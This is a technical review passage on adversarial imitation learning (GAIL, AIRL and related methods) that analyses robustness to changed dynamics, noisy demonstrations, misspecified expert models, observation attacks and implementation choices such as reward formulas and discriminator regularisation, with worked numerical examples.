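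In the experiments, each expert provided 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps. With two training environments, gravity was 50% or 150% of normal, and a third added normal gravity. Chae and colleagues then tested the policies at every 5% between the extremes. The lowest average returns in that range were:

| Method | Hopper, two environments | Hopper, three | Walker2d, two | Walker2d, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
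| RIME | 2,332 | 2,316 | 4,261 | 4,821 |
| GAIL, one discriminator for all environments | 959 | 2,290 | 1,257 | 2,544 |
| GAIL, one discriminator per environment | 845 | 1,277 | 1,289 | 2,343 |
| Behavioural cloning | 649 | 448 | 313 | 595 |

RIME helped most when the training environments were far apart. On Hopper, adding a third environment let single-discriminator GAIL nearly match RIME, so sampling the dynamics more densely can matter as much as the choice of objective. When both gravity and mass varied, RIME trained on only the four extreme combinations achieved a return of at least 2,431 on Hopper across a grid of combinations between them. All these tests lie within the range of the training environments, and no theorem establishes how densely that range must be sampled.

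A policy whose only input is the current state can't detect which dynamics are in effect, whatever objective it is trained on. If it trains on both the original and the swapped doors, it loses in one environment whatever it gains in the other, and the best return it can guarantee in both is 0. Training on several dynamics helps when one policy can do reasonably well in all of them, as seems to be true of moderate changes in gravity.

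### Recent work on imitation across dynamics

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a larger mismatch, in which the learner's simulated body has different limb lengths and joint ranges from the expert's. Some efficient imitation methods start the learner's practice episodes in states from the demonstrations, but here that would mean deforming the robot. The paper's method, GUITAR, instead starts episodes in states visited by the best policy available to the learner's own body. Behavioural cloning did consistently poorly. The experiment shows that starting from attainable states can be useful, but in a new application those states would first have to be found.

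Other methods use only recorded data and optimise for the worst dynamics within a set. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) does this with demonstrations from a single environment, and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) does it when selecting from a pretrained family of policies. The second paper minimises the worst-case difference between the learner's actions and the expert's over all dynamics within a given total variation distance of the original. It measures this difference in the states that the expert's original policy would visit under each set of dynamics. This prepares the learner for unfamiliar states, but the expert's old actions still count as correct. With the doors swapped, a perfect copy of the expert would have zero imitation loss and a return of −3.39.

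Control theorists have gone further towards covering changed dynamics explicitly. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) defines a "total imitation gap" that includes the learner's errors and the effects of a different starting distribution, uncertain dynamics and random disturbances. It combines an imitation policy with an adaptive controller that compensates for uncertainty in the dynamics. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds safety constraints to this approach and demonstrates it on a simulated drone task with unsafe regions. The guarantees depend on the added controller, so they do not carry over to a policy trained with GAIL or AIRL alone.

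A learner could also stop acting where imitation is no longer reliable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies this option for arbitrary changes in dynamics, assuming access to trajectories from the test environment without expert action labels. On the risky ledge, stopping early could prevent a fall, but the robot would lose the reward from the remaining steps.

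## Robustness to poor demonstrations and wrong assumptions

Most of the results so far assume that every demonstration comes from the expert and that the expert's behaviour fits the model. Real datasets often mix good and bad demonstrators, and people are not entropy-regularised planners with a known discount factor.

### Mixed demonstrations

Suppose a share α of the data comes from the expert and the rest from a worse demonstrator, N. The occupancies in the data are then

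ρ_data = α ρ_E + (1−α) ρ_N,

and a learner that matches them exactly reproduces the mixture. A policy's return is linear in its occupancies, so the learner's return is the same mixture of the two returns. That is why, in the two-door example, a learner with 80% expert data and 20% from someone who always chooses b earned only

0.8 × 3.393 − 0.2 × 4.737 = 1.77.

The loss is proportional to the contamination, so a few bad demonstrations do limited harm to the return. They can do much more harm in particular states. In each state, the learner follows the expert with weight

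w(s) = α ρ_E(s) / (α ρ_E(s) + (1−α) ρ_N(s))

and the bad demonstrator with weight 1 − w(s). Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, give this result, although their printed weights use the occupancies of state-action pairs where they should use those of states. If a good driver spends 0.1% of the time in a ditch and a bad one spends 50%, a learner with 80% good data will act like the bad driver 99% of the time it is in a ditch.

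The inferred reward is more fragile than the return. Suppose the expert chooses b once in 10,000 visits to S, and 1% of the data comes from someone who always chooses b. A learner that matches the data exactly loses only 1% of the difference between the two demonstrators' returns. But the log-odds of a over b fall from 9.2 to 4.6, which halves the inferred difference between A and B.

### Weighting demonstrations by confidence

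*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* uses confidence scores to correct for the mixture of expert and non-expert data. The confidence c(s,a) is the probability that a recorded state-action pair came from the expert. By Bayes' rule, weighting each pair by c(s,a)/α, where α is the expert's share of the data, recovers the expert's occupancy measure.

In the 80/20 example, 1,000 recorded visits to S contain about 686 choices of a and 314 of b. Only the expert chooses a, so those pairs have a confidence of 1 and a weight of 1.25. About 114 of the 314 choices of b are the expert's, so their confidence is 0.36 and their weight is 0.45. The weighted counts are 858 and 142, which match the expert's proportions.

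Confidence in this sense describes where a pair came from, not how good it is. An annotator who recognises b as a mistake might score it zero. The learner would then always choose a. Its return would rise, but its inferred reward would be useless, as it was when ten recorded visits to S contained no b.

Scoring every pair takes a lot of work, so the paper offers two methods that need scores for only some of them. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL with the weights. Its theorem bounds the classifier's error, not the learner's return. One term in the bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of scored pairs, and unscored data can reduce that term by at most a third.

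The second method, IC-GAIL, leaves the data unchanged and mixes bad behaviour into the learner's distribution. It matches the mixture αρ_π + (1−α)ρ_N to the data, and the two can be equal only if ρ_π = ρ_E. It estimates ρ_N, the distribution of bad behaviour, by weighting the scored pairs by 1 − c.

The experiments used equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, with scores for 20% of the pairs. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL on the same data by a large margin. They also beat weighted GAIL trained only on the scored pairs, though by less on Walker2d than on other tasks.

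The theory doesn't fully explain IC-GAIL's success. With α at about 0.33, the learner had too little influence on the discriminator, so the experiments gave it a share of 0.7 instead. An exact match would then require

0.7 ρ_π + 0.3 ρ_N = 0.33 ρ_E + 0.67 ρ_N,

and the learner would be only 48% expert. Yet IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks.

Both methods tolerated random noise in the scores on the ant task. This is weaker evidence that they would tolerate human annotators' errors, because the noise averaged zero and the underlying scores came from a classifier pre-trained on the demonstrations. Errors from a person who consistently overrates confident-looking mistakes would not average out.

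Some later methods estimate confidence without any scores, but *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that the estimates can drift towards the bad demonstrations when these are the majority. Comparisons with older methods such as 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which need confidence scores, also need care. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no scores for them, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward instead. That is a different quantity, since earning half the expert's reward does not make each action half as likely to be the expert's.

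### Symmetric losses

Tangkaratt and colleagues avoid confidence scores by giving the discriminator a symmetric loss. Let g be the discriminator's score for a state-action pair, with high scores meaning "expert". The loss is ℓ(g) on demonstrations and ℓ(−g) on data the discriminator should reject. It is symmetric if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is the same constant for every g. GAIL's logistic loss is not symmetric, but the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᵍ) is.

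Suppose expert behaviour makes up a share α of the demonstrations and a share q of the data to reject. The total loss on an expert pair is then proportional to

α ℓ(g) + q ℓ(−g) = (α − q) ℓ(g) + qk.

Similarly, the loss on a non-expert pair becomes (α − q) ℓ(−g) plus a constant. So if α exceeds q, the best discriminator is the same as it would be if the data were perfectly sorted.

In GAIL, the discriminator is trained to reject the learner's own behaviour, so q rises as the learner improves. Once the learner is more than 80% expert, α − q turns negative and the discriminator begins to score the bad demonstrator's behaviour above the expert's. A symmetric loss alone therefore still leads to the 80/20 mixture. Tangkaratt and colleagues solve this by using non-expert data for half of the behaviour to be rejected, which keeps q at or below 0.5. The method then works whenever the expert supplied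 most of the demonstrations, even if the exact share is unknown.

Their theorem states that the optimum is the expert's policy, but it assumes that the learner's occupancies always lie between those of the bad demonstrator and the expert. Without that assumption, the learner overshoots. For a bounded symmetric loss, the learner minimises the total variation distance between the two sides, and with α = 0.8 an exact match requires

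ρ_π = 1.6 ρ_E − 0.6 ρ_N.

If the expert uses the left lane 60% of the time and the bad drivers use it 40% of the time, the learner will overshoot the expert and use it 72% of the time. In the two-door example, no policy can match the target, and the closest one always chooses a. Overshooting helps when the difference between the demonstrators reflects skill, as in the two-door example, but not when it reflects only habit.

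The theorem also assumes access to non-expert data, which the method, RIL-Co, approximates with a step that no theorem covers. It trains two discriminators on separate halves of the demonstrations, and each selects the state-action pairs it scores as least expert for the other to use as non-expert data.

In tests on four simulated robots, up to 43% of the data came from partly trained policies. RIL-Co did best at the three highest noise levels. GAIL with the same symmetric loss was less robust, as expected from the calculation above. On clean data, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co, perhaps because the guessed labels introduce errors.

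### Wrong models of the expert

Even good demonstrators can mislead the learner if they do not choose actions the way the model assumes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which wrong assumptions about the expert are harmless when data are unlimited. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while their weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

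They study three models of the expert. The first always acts optimally. The second is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the action's value if all later choices are optimal. The third is the entropy-regularised expert that AIRL assumes.

| Assumed model | Wrong degree of randomness | Other errors about how the expert chooses | Wrong discount or dynamics |
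|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | does not apply | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | harmless | same optimal policies if the expert's likeliest actions are always the optimal ones | no guarantee |
| Entropy-regularised | harmless | ranking of policies not guaranteed, and no simple condition for the same optimal policies | no guarantee |

If the expert is equally random everywhere, assuming the wrong degree of randomness only rescales the learned reward, as in the earlier case of several experts. But if a driver is tired at one junction and alert at another, the learned reward will make the driver's choices seem less important at the first junction than at the second.

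Confusing the last two models can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose one door gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, and another leads to a room with ten exits that each give a reward of 1. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 compares 1 with 0 and chooses the room 73% of the time. An entropy-regularised expert would also value the chance to choose randomly among the exits, so it would value the room at 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.3 and choose it 96% of the time. A learner that assumes an entropy-regularised expert can explain the observed 73% only by inferring that each exit gives a reward of 1 − log 10 ≈ −1.3. It therefore infers that the first door gives more reward than the exits, although the expert usually chooses the room.

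Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the expert's decision rule from the reward when both are learned from the same demonstrations.

### A wrong discount factor

The 2024 paper measures the error in a reward by a distance that ignores shaping and scale. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount and the agent's actions have any effect, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed for any of the three models.

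The paper explains the result with a three-state environment; the numbers here are added for illustration. From the start, an agent can go directly to the end for a reward of 1, or take a detour with a reward of 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. The expert has a discount factor of 0.95, so the detour's discounted return is 1.9. With an entropy weight of 1, the expert's log-odds of taking the detour are 1.9 − 1 = 0.9.

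A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 needs rewards that satisfy

first step + 0.9 × second step − direct route = 0.9.

Rewards of 0, 2.11 and 1 do so, and they are close to the truth. Rewards of 36, −37.89 and 1 fit equally well, because they differ from the first set only by shaping under a discount of 0.9. But under the expert's real discount of 0.95, the detour is worth 0.01 with the second set, so the direct route ranks first.

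The reversal requires moving more than 20 units of reward from the second step to the first. If the assumed discount were 0.94, it would require moving more than 92 units. The theorem therefore depends on allowing rewards of any size and form, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it may not hold for a restricted class of rewards.

AIRL restricts the reward to depend only on the state. Under the conditions of its recovery theorem, including deterministic and decomposable dynamics, one can calculate the effect of a wrong discount exactly. The expert's log-odds between two actions equal γ times the difference in V between the next states. A learner that assumes γ′ instead infers values of (γ/γ′)V, up to a constant, and the closed form for the policy then gives

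g(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s) + constant.

In this case a small error in the discount causes only a small error in the reward. But the error in the reward is proportional to V, and values can differ much more between states than rewards do. Let γ be 0.9 and γ′ be 0.99. Suppose state X has reward 0.3 and state Y has reward 0, and X is close to a high-reward state, so V is 5 higher in X than in Y. AIRL then learns a reward for X that is 0.15 lower than the reward for Y. A policy trained with γ′ in the original environment still matches the expert perfectly, so the mistake doesn't show there. It matters only if the high-reward state becomes unreachable and a new policy has to choose between X and Y.

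### Wrong dynamics, small errors and the wrong reward class

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong dynamics, using rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action is assumed to have two equally likely outcomes, with a reward of +X for one and −X for the other. The expected reward is then zero. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the expected reward is 0.02X, which grows without limit as X increases. A state-only reward rules out this construction, but matching an expert that acts under different dynamics causes other problems, as the previous section showed.

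Skalse and Abate's third negative result concerns small errors in the observed policy, whatever their source. If A is worth only 0.02 more than B, the expert chooses a 50.4% of the time. Replacing 1% of the data with choices from someone who always chooses b lowers this to just below 50% and reverses the inferred preference. The difference in return is small in this example, but they show that requiring the reward to be large does not help, because most of a large reward can be shaping. The theorem does not cover classes as narrow as state-only rewards, but the earlier example of a nearly perfect fit with the wrong sign shows that these can fail in the same way.

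Restricting the reward class also causes errors if the class excludes the true reward. In the two-door example, suppose choosing a takes effort that lowers the expert's reward by 2. The expert's log-odds of choosing a are then 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so a state-only reward fitted to its choices is slightly higher for B than for A. If the doors are swapped, a new policy trained on this reward chooses a 55% of the time, although a now leads to the bad state and still takes the same effort. Under the true reward, it would choose a 2% of the time. The demonstrations can't reveal this error because only one state in the example offers a choice, which makes them consistent with a state-only reward.

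The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and of Villin and colleagues still hold in a weaker form under misspecification, but they do not ensure that the best available reward is good.

### Experts the learner cannot copy

A learner may also be unable to act as the expert does, because its policy network is too simple or its sensors are worse. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses what different methods can guarantee based on which averages, or moments, the learner tries to match.

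| Moments matched | Examples | What the learner needs | Imitation gap over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | GAIL | access to the environment | order εT |
| Q-values in the expert's states | behavioural cloning | demonstrations only | order εT² |
| The expert's Q-values in the learner's states | DAgger | the environment and an expert who answers questions | order εHT |

Here ε is the remaining mismatch per step, and each method measures it differently. H is the largest drop in total reward that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, querying the expert is about as good as matching rewards. If a mistake is permanent, H can be as large as T.

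These bounds assume that the policy class contains the expert, so that training can make ε arbitrarily small. Otherwise even the best policy in the class has some mismatch ε*, and the argument for reward moments bounds the gap by 2T(ε* + training error).

Suppose an expert walks a narrow, winding ledge for 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. The ledge bends left or right at random, and the learner's sensors cannot detect the bends, so on the ledge it falls with probability ½ at each step and cannot get up again. Another path is wide, needs no skill and gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Cloning copies the expert's choice of the ledge and earns about 1 in total, however many demonstrations it has. A learner that matches the expert's average progress and time spent upright takes the wide path and earns 90.

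Interaction helps here only if the learner matches the right moments. The expert never visits the wide path, so a fully flexible GAIL discriminator would penalize it as heavily as lying at the bottom of the ledge. GAIL's total penalty would even be slightly lower for the ledge, because the learner's first steps there look like the expert's. Asking the expert what to do would not help if the learner only copied the answers, since the expert would recommend the ledge; the learner would have to ask how bad each action is.

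Swamy and colleagues show the value of well-chosen moments with a drone flying through a simulated forest. The expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, so a learner that matches the average action flies straight into the tree, even if the expert corrects it during training. Their method, DAeQuIL, uses moments that reward swerving in either direction, and it gets through the forest.

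Matching rewards can be much harder computationally than matching Q-values. If each of 20 steps offers two actions that lead to different states, a learner that matches rewards has to search about a million action sequences. Matching Q-values splits the search into 20 separate choices between two actions.

Starting practice episodes in states from the demonstrations reduces the search, but it can lead to a worse policy even when the learner can reach those states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* explains that the search considers only policies that visit states similar to the starting states. In the ledge example, a learner that always starts on the ledge never practises on the wide path. The paper proves that it helps to add starting states that the best achievable policy would visit. Recordings of ordinary walkers on the wide path would provide such states, so demonstrations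 too poor to imitate can still be useful as starting points.

Moment matching also requires that the learner can evaluate the moments. In the ledge example it can, because it can see a fall even if it cannot see the bend. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the moments depend on information that only the expert has, such as a passenger's destination. The learner then cannot solve the matching game directly.

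### Perturbed observations

A trained policy can also fail because its inputs are slightly wrong, through sensor noise or a deliberate attack. The guarantees for GAIL and AIRL described so far do not address this, but the horizon argument for behavioural cloning gives a simple bound for any policy. Suppose a perturbation that depends only on the current state changes the policy's action probabilities by at most e in total variation, in every state. Then

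lost return ≤ 2 r_max e / (1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 allows a loss of 20 r_max, a tenth of the largest possible loss. The bound is useful only if someone can prove that e is small, and matching the expert on clean inputs does not make it small. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any change in the action makes e equal to 1.

The available measurements do not favour GAIL. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, trained three models to predict a car's path through real intersections. Two used behavioural cloning, one with a simple network and one with a Transformer, and the third added a GAIL-style discriminator to the simple network. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic. The attack changed each number by up to 0.05, using ten gradient steps to increase the prediction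 error. On clean inputs, all three models had errors below 0.09 metres. Under attack, the errors at the end of the predicted path were, in metres:

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Cloning, Transformer | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| GAIL-style | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The averages over the three crossings are almost identical, between 6.3 and 6.4 metres. Mohan and colleagues did not rescale the inputs, so the attack was more severe for some than for others. A change of 0.05 is tiny for a distance in metres, but if lane curvature is measured per metre, the same change makes a straight road appear to be a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

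The test also provides little evidence about GAIL as Ho and Ermon designed it. The GAIL-style model learned only from recordings, so its actions never affected its later inputs during training. Its predictions did not steer the car either, so the experiment could not measure whether a policy trained by interaction would recover after a perturbed input.

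## Training choices that the theorems leave out

Anyone who implements GAIL or AIRL has to make choices that the theorems do not address, such as how to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. A bad choice of reward can stop the learner from imitating the expert at all.

### Reward formulas and the end of an episode

Researchers have compared four formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, where D is again the estimated probability that a step came from the expert:

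| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), from GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| h = log D − log(1−D), from AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| −h eʰ, from the forward KL variant | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |

If the discriminator is ideal and all episodes have the same length, each reward formula corresponds to minimising some divergence between learner and expert. But in many tasks, episodes end early when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, and implementations usually give no reward after that. The sign of the reward then matters, because the learner can raise its total reward by making episodes longer or shorter.

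*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three states. The expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal state, where the episode ends. From the middle state, the learner can also step back to the start. Suppose it does so once in every episode before reaching the goal. An ideal discriminator then gives 0.5 for the step to the middle, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With GAIL's reward formula and γ = 0.99, the learner's route earns 2.44 and the expert's earns 1.78.

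When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 for both of the expert's steps, so the direct route earns 1.38, a route with one step back earns 2.05, and going back and forth forever earns 34.8. Training therefore cannot settle at the expert's policy.

A reward that is always negative can instead encourage the policy to end episodes early. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps unless a robot falls, and the reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output. A robot that walks exactly like the expert gets D = 0.5, which is a reward of −0.69 per step, or about −69 in total. A robot that falls on the first step with D = 0.01 gets a total of only −4.6. Falling immediately gives the higher total unless D on that step is below about 10⁻³⁰.

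AIRL's reward is zero once the learner matches the expert, so it has no such bias at the end of training. Early in training, though, the discriminator can easily recognise the learner. When the discriminator's output D is 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, and Kostrikov and colleagues observe that learners often end the episode early to avoid these penalties.

They fix this by treating the end of an episode as a separate state that leads only to itself, and letting the discriminator score it like any other state. In the matched example, expert and learner both stay in this state forever, so D is 0.5 there and the learner keeps receiving 0.69 per step. The direct route now earns 69.3, compared with 68.6 for a route with one step back. This restores an assumption behind occupancy matching, that trajectories never end.

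The bias can make imitation look better than it is. On Hopper, where the robot must stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues used GAIL's reward formula with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. The agent learned without demonstrations but still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. In contrast, when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, GAIL's formula failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. Training a second agent on a constant reward is a simple way to find out how much of a GAIL score comes from the bias.

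### Regularising the discriminator

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* confirmed this bias on a much larger scale. On tasks where episodes can end early, GAIL's reward formula did far better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers added the extra end state.

For this 2021 study, researchers at Google trained more than 500,000 agents using one program and varying its settings. The ten tasks covered five simulated walking or running robots and a five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Two of the hand tasks appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with human ones. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner saw only every 20th step. The researchers drew the settings at random, dropped the clearly poor options after a first round, and drew again from the rest. They judged each option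 by the 95th percentile score among agents that used it, which is roughly the best result to expect from 13 random tries.

The bounds for finite demonstrations favour a discriminator of intermediate flexibility. If it is so flexible that it memorises the demonstrations, GAIL's reward is close to zero whatever the learner does, so the learner has no signal to improve from. A sign of this failure is that the discriminator scores the training demonstrations far higher than held-out ones.

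The study found that regularisation made little difference on the four easiest robots but helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer can respond to its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. An earlier comparison that used a single configuration had concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary.

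The best settings were severe. The dropout removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the weight decay was much stronger than is usual in supervised learning. A discriminator with a single hidden layer did best on every task. This fits the theory, since the discriminator had at most a few hundred recorded expert steps to learn from. (The faster rates that Zhou and colleagues prove come from a penalty on the size of the reward, which does not necessarily make the discriminator smooth.)

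A low learning rate for the discriminator can also act as a regulariser. Without regularisation inside the network, the best discriminator learning rate was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Comparing regularisers at one fixed learning rate can therefore give misleading results.

Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Regularisation limits how much the discriminator's output can change per unit of input, so the output depends on the units used, which it would not for an ideal discriminator.

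The researchers ranked all these settings by the true reward, which people who use imitation learning usually do not have. Their results therefore show what adversarial imitation can do when it is well tuned. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in a common setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Those methods have not clearly outperformed adversarial ones since then, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes their results as mixed.

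### Human demonstrations

Most experiments on GAIL and AIRL use artificial demonstrations, which come from a trained agent. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared these with human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks and found that several of the best training choices differed between the two. AIRL's reward formula worked best with artificial demonstrations, and GAIL's worked best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions helped with artificial demonstrations but hurt with human ones. More regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations.

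A likely reason is that the learner could not match the human data exactly. People pause to think, and they could stop recording when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. AIRL's formula corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the learner visits a state the expert never visits. GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so an unavoidable mismatch cannot dominate the reward. The same reasoning would explain why actions hurt, since a learner that makes the same movement at a different speed needs different actions.

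These results are weak evidence for any particular setting because they cover only two tasks, some of the hammer demonstrations had probably failed, and the people who recorded the data were not optimising exactly the reward the study used for scoring. They are better evidence that tuning on artificial demonstrations may not prepare a method for human ones.

### A reward formula found by search

The four formulas in the table come from people's choices of divergence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* instead used a language model to search for a formula. Starting from those four, the model repeatedly combined pairs into new candidates. Each candidate then served to train a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The score was the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, so the search did not need the true reward.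 After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

0.5 × sigmoid(h) × (tanh(h) + 1),

where h is AIRL's reward. This simplifies to D³/(D² + (1−D)²), which is 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. A step that the discriminator rates at 0.1 thus earns 0.5% as much as a step that matches the expert, compared with 15% under GAIL's formula. The paper suggests that ignoring such poor steps, and never paying more than 1, makes training more stable.

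The new formula clearly beat the others on two further games. On five simulated robots it had the best average, although AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median. On the games, its advantage over GAIL's formula depended on the regulariser. The table gives average scores over the three games, where 1 is the expert's level:

| Regulariser | GAIL's formula | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
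| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the 2021 study, was by far the worst for GAIL here. Advice based on experiments with simulated robots may therefore not apply to other kinds of task.

The formula has no guarantee because it does not correspond to a valid divergence. Suppose a learner spends a third of its time on things the expert never does and otherwise behaves like the expert. With an ideal discriminator, its average reward is 0.277, higher than the 0.25 for a perfect match. Under GAIL's formula, the same learner would average 0.61 and a perfect match 0.69. Training can still work because each policy update holds the discriminator fixed and so moves towards the expert's behaviour, but the divergence argument no longer explains why.

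The formula is also always positive, so, like GAIL's, it is biased towards long episodes. This bias helps in games where the player scores more by surviving longer. In the three-state example, where the expert finishes as quickly as possible, the formula favours going back and forth unless one adds the extra end state.

### Reusing old samples, and what the reward forgets

GAIL's objective compares the expert with the current policy, so every update needs new episodes. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, training can take 25 million environment steps. Their method stores all past steps in a buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from it. This reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average.

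To compare the expert with the current policy alone, one could weight each stored sample by how much more often that policy would visit it, but these weights are hard to estimate and make the updates noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out, and the method still worked well. The 2021 study also got its best results with the largest buffers.

Fu and colleagues include samples from the previous 20 iterations when they train the discriminator, but for a different reason. They note that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. Suppose a robot starts on its back and the discriminator learns to give this a low score. Once the robot can walk, it no longer produces examples of lying down, and further training can change the score there to almost anything. This does not harm the walking policy, but a new policy trained from scratch on the saved reward starts with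 the robot on its back, where the reward has become unreliable. Fu and colleagues say that including old samples helps only somewhat. On the ant, 20 iterations amount to 200,000 steps, and the signal can still be lost for anything the robot stopped doing before that.

Old samples also distort AIRL's reward, because its discriminator contains the current policy's action probabilities. With an ideal discriminator,

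f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s,a) / ρ_old(s,a)),

where ρ_old is the occupancy measure of the stored samples. The last term disappears only if the stored samples match the expert. In the two-door example, suppose the learner already has the expert's policy, which chooses a with probability 0.858, but half of the samples come from an earlier policy that chose each door half the time. The samples then show a 67.9% of the time. The last term adds log(0.858/0.679) = 0.23 to f for choosing a and for leaving A, and log(0.142/0.321) = −0.82 for choosing b and for leaving B. The difference in f between choosing a and choosing b therefore grows from 1.8 to 2.85, and since γ = 0.9, h(A) − h(B) is 2.85/0.9 = 3.17. Leaving A also has a value of f that is 1.05 higher than leaving B. The fitted g then makes A worth 3.17 + 1.05 = 4.2 more than B, when the true difference is 2.

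With a window of 20 iterations, this error fades once the policy has stopped changing, but it fades much more slowly with a buffer that keeps everything. This may partly explain why, in the 2021 study, putting the policy inside the discriminator considerably worsened imitation, mainly with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. Someone who wants only the policy can leave that term out and keep a large buffer. Learning the reward, however, requires recent samples to make f accurate and older ones to stop it from forgetting, and no theorem establishes how to balance the two.

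### How fast the discriminator should learn

The convergence theorems conflict on how to balance policy and discriminator updates. Guan and colleagues' analysis requires many discriminator updates for each policy update, while Cai and colleagues' requires the discriminator to change slowly relative to the policy.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In the 2021 study, doubling the number of discriminator updates slightly improved results on the hand tasks, which fits Guan and colleagues' approach. But discriminators without internal regularisation worked best with very low learning rates, which fits Cai and colleagues' condition. A discriminator that learns too slowly gives the learner outdated feedback, while one that learns too fast can separate learner and expert so well that it rates all the learner's behaviour as equally bad.

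The balance matters most at the start. In the 2021 study, a policy warm-started by behavioural cloning usually got worse as soon as adversarial training began, because the discriminator and the network that estimates future reward were still random. Warm-starting improved final performance very little in most environments. An obvious remedy is to train the discriminator for a while before the first policy update, as recent work on language models does.

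### Adversarial imitation of language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied these methods to language models, using written answers as the demonstrations. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model learns to reason while a critic learns to tell its answers from an expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is a judge's estimate of how likely an answer is to be the reference answer. Most of the problems from robotics recur in some form.

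The sign of the reward also matters in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which combines a discriminator with an automatic check of correctness, such as running a program's tests. A wrong answer receives zero reward, and a correct one receives a function of D. If that function were log D, every correct answer would receive less than a wrong one, and the model would learn to answer incorrectly, just as the robot learned to fall. The method therefore uses D itself, which is always between 0 and 1 and corresponds to a valid divergence.

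*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses log D as the reward for a whole response. The reward's negative sign is harmless there because the model gives exactly one response to each prompt, so it cannot avoid the penalty by stopping early.

Discriminators also rely on superficial differences. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator the full text of human and generated stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when they gave it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Like regularisation, this restricts which differences the discriminator can use, but someone has to decide which features matter.

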